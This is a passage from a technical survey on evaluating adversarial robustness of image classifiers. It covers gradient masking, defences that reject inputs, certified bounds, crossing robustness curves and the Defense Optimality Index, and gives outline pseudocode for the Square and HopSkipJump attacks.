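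With a random start, the attack begins somewhere between −ε and ε and stays there. It succeeds only if it starts at 4 or beyond, which for ε above 4 has probability $(\varepsilon - 4)/(2\varepsilon)$. That is 25% at a budget of 8, 37.5% at 16 and 45% at 40. Over many such inputs, the measured curve would stay at zero up to 4, then rise and level off just under 50%, which is the plateau that gradient masking can produce. An image has thousands of values instead of one, so a random start is much less likely to land on an adversarial example, and the plateau can be far lower.

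Several of the tests detect this failure. The curve never reaches 100%, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, and an attack prepared on the unrounded model with a budget of 8 transfers immediately. An attacker who knows about the rounding can also bypass it by computing the score with rounding but choosing the direction from the unrounded slope of −1. The attack then moves right and succeeds at 4. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the real model forwards and, when computing gradients, replaces only the component that blocks them with a smooth approximation.

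They describe three sources of masking: rounding, randomness in the model, and very long chains of computation, whose gradients shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

### Thermometer encoding before and after an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

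One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, this turns a smooth input into steps. Its designers built a white-box attack for the encoded inputs and also used it for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues instead attacked the defence using BPDA, with a ramp in place of each step. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it.

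| Defence | Claimed | Under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

With encoding alone, accuracy had already fallen to 1% at half the distortion budget. Encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than the model of Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding and kept 47% accuracy in the same study. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training, which had prepared the network only for the designers' weaker attack.

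The original evaluation of the combined defence included evidence that its 80% accuracy under white-box attack was wrong. A transfer attack, using adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained model, reduced accuracy to 67%, 13 percentage points lower than the white-box attack had. This result gave little idea of the size of the error. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy by another 37 points.

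### Defences that reject inputs

A robust accuracy of zero can also be misleading. Scionis and colleagues measured 0.0% for one CIFAR-10 model at AutoAttack's usual budgets in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The model comes from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) and is designed to reject inputs on which its confidence is low. Scionis and colleagues always take the highest-scoring class as the prediction, so the model cannot reject any input in their evaluation.

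The training method makes that option essential. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label to altered images. Stutz and colleagues instead teach it to spread its probability evenly over all the classes as the change grows. For a change $\delta$ and a training budget ε of 0.03, the target is a mixture that gives weight $\lambda$ to the correct label and $1 - \lambda$ to an even spread, where

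$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}.$$

At a tenth of the budget, the target probability of the correct class is down to 41%. At half the budget it is 10.1%, and the other nine classes have just under 10% each. Even a network that learned these targets perfectly would then give the correct class a lead of only about a tenth of a percentage point, so an attacker who only needs a different class to come first would have to change the probabilities very little.

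To score such a model, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold $\tau$ that rejects at most 1% of the unmodified images that the model classifies correctly. They then measure the error among inputs that pass:

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : \text{some permitted } x' \text{ has a wrong label and confidence} \ge \tau\}}{\#\{i : \text{some permitted } x' \text{ has confidence} \ge \tau\}}.$$

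They ran the same ℓ∞ attack, at a budget of 0.03, with and without the threshold.

| CIFAR-10 model | Error without rejection | Error with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 95.0% | 63.0% |

Rejection lowers the calibrated model's error by 32 percentage points but barely changes the ordinary model's. Leaving it out therefore explains much of the calibrated model's zero accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Without rejection, the model had only 5% accuracy even in its designers' own test, and the slightly larger budget and stronger attacks used by Scionis and colleagues could account for the remaining drop to zero. Even with rejection, the model would not be a strong ℓ∞ defence. When Stutz and colleagues pooled all their attacks, its error with rejection rose to 68.4%, compared with 45.1% for the model of Mądry and colleagues.

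The evidence for ℓ1 and ℓ2 is less direct but supports the same conclusion. With rejection, the calibrated model's pooled error was 58.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 24 and 52.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while the model of Mądry and colleagues had an error above 97% in both cases. Those budgets are two and four times as large, respectively, as the ones at which Scionis and colleagues measured 0.0%. A model that still avoids confident errors on over 40% of images at the larger budgets is unlikely to make them on every image at the smaller ones, so the missing rejection option is probably the main reason for these zeros too.

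A curve for a defence of this kind must count an attack as successful only if the adversarial image gets a wrong label with a confidence of at least $\tau$. Standard minimum-norm attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where two classes are nearly tied and neither can have much more than 50% probability. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the threshold was about 0.6, so the model would reject nearly everything these attacks return and would look far more robust than it is. Stutz and colleagues therefore wrote attacks that maximize the confidence in a wrong class. An evaluator also has to report how many unmodified images the model rejects, because a model can avoid all errors by rejecting every image.

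### When every test passes

The sanity tests cannot detect an attack that is weak in the same way everywhere. Suppose that, for all eight correctly classified images among the ten used earlier, the attack had found distances twice the true minimums. The measured curve would then be the true curve stretched to double its width. It would still rise with the budget and reach 100%, so its shape would not look suspicious. The true distances would be 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2.5, 4.5, 6 and 10, so the true success rate at 8/255 would be 87.5%, while the measured rate is 62.5%.

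Convergence can be just as misleading. Stutz and colleagues tried several versions of one ℓ∞ attack on their SVHN model, which had 2.1% error without an attack. Some versions used backtracking, which undoes any step that fails to improve the attack's objective and reduces the step size.

| Attack on the SVHN model | Iterations | Error with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Without backtracking | 60 | 2.6% |
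| Without backtracking | 300 | 2.6% |
| With backtracking | 200 | 5.0% |
| With backtracking | 1,000 | 22.8% |
| With backtracking | 2,000 | 23.3% |
| Seven attacks pooled, 84 restarts in all | – | 39.1% |

Running the first version for five times as long changed nothing, so an evaluator relying on that test would have reported a nearly unbreakable model. The version with backtracking also seems to have converged by 1,000 iterations, yet pooling more attacks and restarts added another 16 points. For ordinary adversarial training on SVHN, the pool added only 3.9 points, reaching 56.0% against 52.1% for the best single run. A large gap between the best run and the pool is a warning sign because it suggests that more attacks might find still more errors.

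Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that completely ineffective defences could satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not. Athalye and colleagues also warned that their five signs of gradient masking might be incomplete, but researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as free of the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise, and they argue that the signs do not cover every case and so cannot settle whether a defence masks gradients.

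Pooling attacks does not fix a failed evaluation if the attacks share a weakness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that all the attacks in their pool use gradients, so the pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise asking why a defence might stop existing attacks, then building an attack around the answer. They also recommend testing any new attack on defences already known to be broken, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

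### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

While attacks give upper bounds on accuracy, a certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance $c_i$ of an image $x_i$. The certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and for which $c_i$ is at least ε. For the same model, images and norm,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{certified}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{attack}}(\varepsilon).$$

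Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, plotted over all budgets, form a band that contains the true robust accuracy curve. The width of the band at a given budget is the share of images that no attack has defeated but that have not been proven robust.

Suppose someone certifies the eight images from the example at distances of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2, 4, 5 and 9, in units of 1/255. At a budget of 8/255, the attack leaves three of the ten images correctly classified and the proofs cover one, so the true accuracy is between 10% and 30%. If the attack's distances are twice the true ones, the true accuracy is 10%, the bottom of that range. From the certificates, a reader could tell that 30% might be far too high, but not whether the attack was weak or the proofs were loose.

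If accuracy under attack falls below certified accuracy, either the proof is wrong or the attack is invalid, perhaps because it exceeds the distortion budget or produces pixel values outside the valid range.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible, but in 2019 they saw two obstacles. Verifying even a modestly sized network was often computationally intractable, so most methods worked only on networks designed with the proof in mind. The best defences without proofs also often had much higher estimated robustness than anything researchers could certify. A certificate for one network doesn't give a lower limit on another's robustness, so these defences had only the upper limit from attacks. A certificate also covers only the images checked, so certified accuracy on a test set is still an estimate for new images, with the same sampling error as any other accuracy.

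## Comparing defences when their curves cross

Dominance works for defences as it does for attacks, except that the better defence has the higher accuracy curve. A dominant defence ranks first at every budget, but if two accuracy curves cross, the ranking depends on which budget the evaluator picks.

Ranking defences at a single budget may mislead because their curves can cross. The budget used for a leaderboard is a convention, so the resulting order may be an artefact of it. How strong this objection is depends on how often curves cross and whether they cross at budgets anyone cares about.

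### How curves cross

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that two classifiers' curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other.

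Their construction uses single numbers as inputs. An example built the same way has three inputs of class 0, at −10.5, −12.5 and −12.5, and four of class 1, at 11.5, 11.5, 13.5 and 13.5. One classifier switches from class 0 to class 1 at −10 and the other at +10. Both classify all seven inputs correctly. For budgets below 20, an attacker can defeat the first classifier only on class 0 and the second only on class 1, so the two curves can be shaped independently.

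| Budget | First classifier, still correct | Second classifier, still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

The lead changes at every step. A theorem like this shows what is possible and says nothing about how common it is, so Risse and colleagues also tested published CIFAR-10 models. These were small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. One had ordinary training, and the other four used different defences:

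- adversarial training (AT)
- training on a provable bound on the worst-case loss (KW)
- adversarial training plus a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images (MMR + AT)
- a version of that penalty for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at once (MMR-UNIV)

The table converts their ℓ∞ error rates into robust accuracy.

| Budget | Ordinary | AT | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
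| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, while KW goes from third to first. The gaps are far too large to be sampling error on the full test set, and all three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use.

The experiment is limited evidence about current defences. The best of these networks keeps 27% accuracy at 8/255, while the strongest entries on RobustBench keep more than 70%. The MMR + AT model was trained for a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the distortion allowed at 8/255. The figures also come from PGD with a library's standard settings, and a stronger attack might lower accuracy more in some columns than in others.

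Few papers at the time reported results at enough budgets to reveal such crossings. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single budget, five at a handful, and five at many. Three of the last five studied randomized smoothing, which produces a certified distance for each image anyway.

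### Trading accuracy for robustness

Curves often cross because one defence gives up clean accuracy to gain robustness. Göpfert and colleagues drew curves for two linear classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had used to demonstrate this trade-off. The label $y$ is −1 or +1. One strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. The classifier $f_{\text{rob}}$ uses only the strong feature, while $f_{\text{avg}}$ averages the weak ones.

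Suppose $p$ is 0.7, $\eta$ is 0.2 and $d$ is 400. The average of the weak features then has mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so $f_{\text{avg}}$ errs only when the average is at least four standard deviations from its mean. An ℓ∞ attack moves every weak feature, and so their average, by ε, which reduces the accuracy of $f_{\text{avg}}$ to $\Phi\big((0.2 - \varepsilon)/0.05\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other classifier, which relies on the strong feature, stays at 70% accuracy until ε reaches 1 and the attacker can flip that feature.

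| ℓ∞ budget | $f_{\text{avg}}$ | $f_{\text{rob}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 70% |

The curves cross near 0.17. A leaderboard at 0.1 would put $f_{\text{avg}}$ far ahead and one at 0.2 would reverse the order.

This trade-off isn't always necessary. Göpfert and colleagues also plot an example from Nakkiran (2019) in which each of many features equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise. A linear classifier that sums the features is accurate if there are enough of them, but a small shift in every feature outweighs the slight imbalance it relies on. A classifier that first rounds each feature to −1 or +1 has the same clean accuracy, and no change smaller than 1 affects it. Its curve dominates the linear classifier's, but the model is more complicated.

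Real defences trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, as the RobustBench table shows. In it, Croce and colleagues list MixedNUTS, a mixture of two classifiers, with 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The model just above it, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), has 93.25% and 70.69%. MixedNUTS is more accurate at zero distortion but less accurate at 8/255, so the two models' curves must cross in between.

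### The case for a fixed threat model

Croce and colleagues want every defence tested under the threat model for which its designers trained it. They criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences against kinds of change they weren't trained for and for using excessively large perturbations. On this view, if a defence trained for 8/255 fails at 24/255, that doesn't refute any claim made for it. A fixed norm and budget also give everyone the same target, so anyone can refute a reported accuracy by finding more adversarial examples within 8/255, without computing a whole curve.

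The argument about refutation holds against claims that a model is "robust" without a stated budget. It is weaker against curves, because each point on a curve is a claim about a stated budget, and a smaller adversarial change refutes it in the same way. Comparability is a better argument for a fixed budget. If researchers could choose their own budgets, one team could report AT in the table above at 1/255 and another could report KW at 8/255, and both defences would come first. A fixed budget prevents this. Requiring everyone to publish the full curve would too, but readers would still need a way to rank a hundred curves.

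Testing models at the budget they were trained for suits comparisons between training methods, but attackers of a deployed model don't have to respect that budget. Training methods can also overfit to a shared target budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two MMR + AT models, for MNIST and for a similar dataset of clothing images, changed slope close to their training budget of 0.1. They suggest that a training method could score well by moving the decision boundary just past the target, without achieving much else. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared models adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 and concluded that robustness does not transfer across budgets.

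The rule that a permitted change should not alter what the image shows sets an upper limit on the budget, but it doesn't determine that the budget should be 8/255. Risse and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images with different labels. After they removed duplicates and corrupted images, the closest pair they found differed by 0.27 in ℓ∞. With a budget of half that distance, about 34/255, an attacker can turn both images into the same midpoint, so no classifier can be right on both. Budgets of 6/255, 8/255 and 12/255 are all well below this limit.

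The number of queries needed to compute a whole curve has become less of an obstacle. Scionis and colleagues' largest ensemble produces one with less than twice the queries that AutoAttack can need at a single distortion budget.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient. On their leaderboard, they mark entries that pursue other goals, such as compact networks or robustness that adapts to each input instead of a single radius. The leaderboard supports the claim that one defence is better than another at 8/255. Whether that defence is also better at neighbouring budgets has to be tested, and the answer seems to differ between norms.

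### Rank changes among thirty defences

Scionis and colleagues ranked their 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, by accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten perturbation budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places across these budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

Ranks can exaggerate the differences between models, because many models have similar accuracies. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the usual one for CIFAR-10, the models in 9th and 14th place have accuracies of 65.6% and 62.2% under the ensemble. Those five places span only 3.4 percentage points, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. At very large budgets, most accuracies are near zero, so a few images can determine the order. Some of the movement is therefore probably noise, but the count of 17 doesn't show how much.

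### The defence frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues turn the attack frontier around. For each image they take the smallest distance that the attack ensemble found on each model, and keep the largest of these over all the models in the pool $\mathcal{M}$:

$$d^{\star}_{\text{def}}(x) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} d(x; f).$$

The accuracy curve for these distances is the defence frontier. It belongs to an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a model's accuracy curve divided by the area under the frontier, with both areas measured up to the budget $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ at which the frontier reaches zero:

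$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho^{\star}_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}.$$

A score of 1 means that no model in the pool did better on any image.

There is a simpler way to read the formula. As in the AOI, each image adds its distance divided by $N$ to the area. Here no distance exceeds $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$, so nothing is cut off, and the area is just the mean distance, with misclassified images counted at zero. This gives

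$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_{g \in \mathcal{M}} d_i(g)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every model. Ranking defences by DOI is therefore the same as ranking them by mean distance.

The table compares this ranking with accuracy at the usual budget for five CIFAR-10 models, all measured with 12,000 queries per image. DOI scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Norm and budget | Model | Accuracy at that budget | DOI |
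|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 70.3% | 59.5 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Maini and colleagues | 58.9% | 60.4 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Jiang and colleagues | 62.2% | 73.9 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Cui and colleagues | 67.9% | 83.8 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 66.7% | 87.7 |

At an ℓ2 distortion of 0.5, the model of Wang and colleagues leads that of Maini and colleagues, which was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together, by 11.4 points. That is more than five standard errors even if we treat the two results as independent. The Maini model has a slightly higher DOI because its mean distance is about 1.5% longer, but a lead that small might disappear on another thousand images. The evidence that the curves cross is much stronger than the evidence for the DOI order, because a model that trails by 11 points at 0.5 can reach about the same total area only if it is well ahead at other distortions.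 Scionis and colleagues show the two curves crossing beyond 0.5.

The model of Jiang and colleagues, trained against ℓ1 changes, rises further, from 14th of 20 at 0.5 to third by DOI. Its mean distance is about 24% longer than that of Wang and colleagues' model.

The ℓ∞ comparison is less clear. Cui and colleagues' model leads by 1.2 points at 8/255, or 12 images out of 1,000. Since both models were tested on the same images, the standard error depends on how many images only one of them classified correctly under attack. If there were 100 such images, the standard error would be about 10 images, and a lead of 12 would be unremarkable. The lead is at least two standard errors only if there were 36 or fewer, and two separately trained networks could easily produce more.

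On the full test set of 10,000 images, Croce and colleagues list what appear to be the same two models at 67.73% and 66.10%. That gap of 1.6 points is about 2.4 standard errors without allowing for pairing, so Cui and colleagues' model is probably better at 8/255.

Gowal and colleagues' model still has a mean distance nearly 5% longer in the smaller sample. That figure also has a sampling error, which Scionis and colleagues don't estimate. If the standard deviation of the distances is about equal to their mean, each mean is uncertain by about 3%, and only the image-by-image differences could show whether the 5% gap is more than sampling error.

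If both rankings are right, the curves must cross. They most likely cross beyond 8/255, because Gowal and colleagues' model also has the lower clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues say the only ℓ∞ crossing of this kind they observed was between two ImageNet models, which is hard to reconcile with their own scores for the two models compared here.

Apart from this pair, ranking by DOI instead of by accuracy at 8/255 changes little under ℓ∞. Gowal and colleagues' model rises from third to first, two pairs of neighbours swap places, and the DOI separates three models that all have 0.0% accuracy at 8/255. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, seventeen of the twenty models have accuracies between 58% and 77%, so much of the difference between them appears at larger budgets. The same seventeen range from 30% to 68% at 8/255 in ℓ∞. The objection to using a single budget is therefore much stronger for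 the CIFAR-10 ranking in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞.

Ranking defences by the index doesn't require choosing a budget, but the ranking still depends on the norm. Gowal and colleagues' model ranks first in ℓ∞ but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Risse and colleagues showed with linear classifiers that two curves can also cross in one norm and not in another. Changing the norm stretches each curve horizontally by an amount that depends on the classifier's weights, so two curves that never meet in ℓ∞ can cross in ℓ2.

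### What the index rewards

Scionis and colleagues name the DOI's dependence on the pool as a limitation, and they have released a fixed pool so that new defences are measured against the same frontier. The dependence affects the scores more than the ranking, as a small example shows. Two defences, A and B, have these distances on ten images, in units of 1/255, with zero for images they misclassify before any attack.

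| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Defence B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 30 |

The distances add up to 76 for A, 97 for B and 115 for the frontier, so A scores 66.1 and B scores 84.3. Adding a third defence that misclassifies the first nine images but withstands distortions up to 40/255 on the tenth raises the frontier's total to 125 and lowers the scores to 60.8 and 77.6. Adding or removing a defence always scales the others' scores by the same factor, so it can never change their order. But a score of 80 in one pool can't be compared with a score of 75 in another.

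The weight on large budgets is a more serious problem. A is ahead at every budget below 9/255, and B is ahead from 10/255 until both reach zero. B wins on the DOI because of its last few images, especially the two at 24/255 and 30/255. If no realistic attacker could make changes that large unnoticed, each of those two images should count for no more than one that withstands attacks up to the largest budget that matters, but the mean does not cap their contribution.

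The common summaries of a curve split over this pair.

| Summary | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 60% | 40% |
| Median distance | 9/255 | 5/255 |
| Mean distance | 7.6/255 | 9.7/255 |
| Average accuracy from 4/255 to 12/255 | 51% | 43% |
| Average accuracy from 8/255 to 16/255 | 16% | 35% |

Clean accuracy is the starting point of the curve. It matters when most inputs are not adversarial, but it contains no information about attacks. The median distance is also a single point on the curve, set by the models rather than chosen by the evaluator, and it ignores how much distortion the hardest images require.

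Averaging accuracy over a stated range of budgets is a reasonable compromise because it uses more than one point and leaves out budgets that don't matter. But the choice of range can reverse the ranking of defences, as it can for attacks, and the last two rows of the table are an example. The evaluator should therefore choose the range based on the threat model, before seeing the curves.

When two curves cross, no single number can replace the crossing point. "A is better below 9/255 and B from 10/255" is short enough to print, and a reader with a particular attacker in mind can use it to choose a defence. Scionis and colleagues similarly treat their own measure, the area, as a complement to the curves, and advise practitioners to consider where along the curve robustness matters for their use.

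### Dividing by clean accuracy

Accuracy curves and ASR curves can rank the same two defences differently, even at the same budget and with the same attack, because the ASR's denominator differs between models. The following comparison of Cui and colleagues' model with Gowal and colleagues' model at 8/255 uses figures published by Croce and colleagues.

| Per 10,000 test images | Cui and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues |
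|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 9,216 | 8,874 |
| Correct under attack | 6,773 | 6,610 |
| Lost to the attack | 2,443 | 2,264 |
| ASR | 26.5% | 25.5% |

Cui and colleagues' model gives more correct answers under attack, and yet a larger share of its correct answers can be spoiled. It starts with 3.9% more correct images than the other model and ends with only 2.5% more. In general, the two orders disagree whenever the model with the higher robust accuracy has a proportionally larger lead in clean accuracy. (The difference in ASR is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the results as independent, so the reversal itself could be due to chance.)

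Dividing by clean accuracy also moves the crossings. All ASR curves start at zero, while accuracy curves start at each model's clean accuracy. A model with lower clean accuracy, but whose accuracy falls more slowly, may have the lower ASR from the smallest budgets onward, long before its accuracy curve overtakes the other model's.

ASR suits comparisons between attacks on one model, because they share a denominator. It can be badly misleading for comparing defences. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" is right on 10% of the test set, and no attack can change its answers. Its ASR is zero at every budget, so no defence can have a better ASR curve.

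## Comparing defences across attack scenarios

The comparisons of defences so far have assumed a white-box attacker. Attackers with less access also distort the image by a measurable amount, so one plot can show a defence's accuracy curves under white-box, transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks. A perfect white-box attacker would have the lowest curve, because someone with full access could run the other attacks too. At any distortion budget, the vertical gap between that curve and another is the share of images that the other attacker fails to defeat for lack of access. The horizontal gap is the extra distortion that attacker needs to reduce the defence to the same accuracy.

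With real attacks, the gap between curves also depends on how good each attack is. The curves can show the effect of access only if they share at least a norm, a goal (untargeted or targeted) and a set of test images. Attacks that query the model also need a common query limit, and transfer attacks need a common substitute model, because changing either can move a curve a long way even when the defence is the same.

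### Fifteen attacks on sixteen models

Dong and colleagues plotted attack success rate against distortion for eight models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, including one undefended network in each group. They used 15 attacks: five white-box, four transfer, four score-based and two decision-based. These comprise 12 different methods, because FGSM, BIM and BIM's momentum variant each appear as both white-box and transfer attacks. The researchers tested targeted and untargeted versions in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ wherever a method allowed it. Both decision-based attacks work only in ℓ2, so only the ℓ2 results cover all four scenarios.

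The table gives two points from each of several untargeted ℓ∞ curves on CIFAR-10. The percentage is the accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and the number in brackets is the median distance, roughly the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. PGD-AT is the model of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. RSE (random self-ensemble) adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions from several passes. NES, SPSA and NATTACK are score-based attacks limited to 20,000 queries per image.

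| Attack | Undefended | PGD-AT | TRADES | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 87.3% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| BIM, white-box | 0.0% (0.002) | 48.3% (0.030) | 56.8% (0.037) | 23.5% (0.018) |
| BIM, transfer | 70.3% (0.049) | 70.2% (0.055) | 72.2% (0.069) | 60.0% (0.041) |
| NES | 0.0% (0.004) | 65.5% (0.048) | 66.7% (0.055) | 79.7% (0.293) |
| SPSA | 0.0% (0.003) | 61.1% (0.042) | 64.9% (0.049) | 78.7% (0.208) |
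| NATTACK | 0.0% (0.002) | 48.6% (0.030) | 55.8% (0.037) | 48.6% (0.031) |

PGD-AT keeps 17 percentage points more accuracy under NES than under white-box BIM. Most of this gap is due to NES rather than to the hidden gradients, because NATTACK has no access to the gradients either and gets within 0.3 points of BIM. On TRADES, NATTACK lowers accuracy one point further than BIM does, so the 20-step white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples on at least 1% of the images.

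The undefended network loses all its accuracy to the white-box attack but keeps 70.3% under transfer, the same as PGD-AT to within sampling error. This tie depends on the substitute model. Dong and colleagues prepared their transfer attacks on TRADES (and on PGD-AT when TRADES was the target), because examples made on the other models rarely transferred to these two. Examples made on an undefended substitute might have lowered the undefended network's accuracy far more. The transfer attacks also ran for 10 steps and the white-box attacks for 20, so the gap between their results isn't due only to the attacker's access to the model.

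Clean accuracy explains part of the transfer ranking. Convex, a certified defence in the same benchmark, had the lowest accuracy of the eight CIFAR-10 models under transferred BIM, at 56.7%. But its clean accuracy was only 66.3%, so by the earlier conversion the attack succeeded on about 14% of the images Convex had classified correctly, compared with about 24% for the undefended network.

### What became of the findings

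Dong and colleagues highlight three findings. The first is that the ranking of two defences can change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack iterations. Later studies of crossing curves support this finding for budgets.

The second finding is that the adversarially trained models were the most robust, even under threat models they had not been trained for. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found something similar on ImageNet, using 13 black-box attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against a standard model and 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained model from 2020. Models built to resist AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better, so *RobustBlack* suggests white-box robustness as a proxy for black-box robustness.

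The claim about norms has held up less well. Training against ℓ∞ changes usually also helps against ℓ2 changes, compared with no defence, but in the ranking by Scionis and colleagues, the model that ranked first against ℓ∞ attacks came only 16th of 20 against ℓ2 attacks.

The third finding is that randomised defences resist query-based attacks. The table supports this for NES and SPSA, under which RSE kept more accuracy than any other CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark. It doesn't support it for NATTACK, which reduced RSE's accuracy to the level of PGD-AT and well below TRADES.

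*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, the 2020 conference version of the study, also reports that simple input transformations such as JPEG compression sometimes gave much higher accuracy against query attacks. Later work has weakened that result. Djilani and colleagues cite a study in which preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective if the attacker ignored it, but attacks designed to account for it easily overcame it.

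Momentum and random resizing made BIM's adversarial examples transfer better on ImageNet. They made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where PGD-AT kept between 70.0% and 70.4% accuracy against BIM and the two variants. Dong and colleagues suggest that BIM overfits the substitute model more easily when images have more pixels. A transfer attack that does no better than BIM on CIFAR-10 may therefore still do better on larger images.

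### A score-based attack: Square

Square, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches at random and keeps whatever helps. It uses the same margin as FMN, which is negative once the label is wrong. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

```
cover the image with vertical stripes, shifting each colour
    in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random
query the model and compute the margin L
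while L ≥ 0 and queries remain:
    take the side length h from a schedule that shrinks during the run
    choose a random position for an h × h square
    for each of the three colours:
        set the change inside the square to +ε or −ε at random
    clip the pixel values to the range 0 to 1
    query the model and compute the new margin
    if it is smaller than L: keep the new image and update L
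    else:                    go back to the previous image
```

Each round uses one query. A square that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image is 7 pixels wide, and one that covers 2.5% is 5 pixels wide. The attack starts with large squares to make fast progress, then uses smaller ones for finer corrections. It uses no gradients, so a defence that only masks its gradients doesn't stop it.

Square is a fixed-budget attack that keeps nearly every perturbation value at the edge of the permitted range throughout the run. Plotting its attack success rate against distortion therefore requires a separate run at each budget.

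### A decision-based attack: HopSkipJump

A decision-based attacker sees only a label, which usually stays the same after a small change and so gives no hint of progress. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) therefore starts from an image that the model already mislabels and works back towards the original along the decision boundary, where small changes do affect the label. In ℓ2, the steps are:

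```
find any image that the model mislabels, such as random noise
binary search between it and the original x
    for a mislabelled point x_1 next to the boundary
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    draw B = 100·√t random directions u_1, ..., u_B
    for each one: query a point slightly away from x_t in direction u_b
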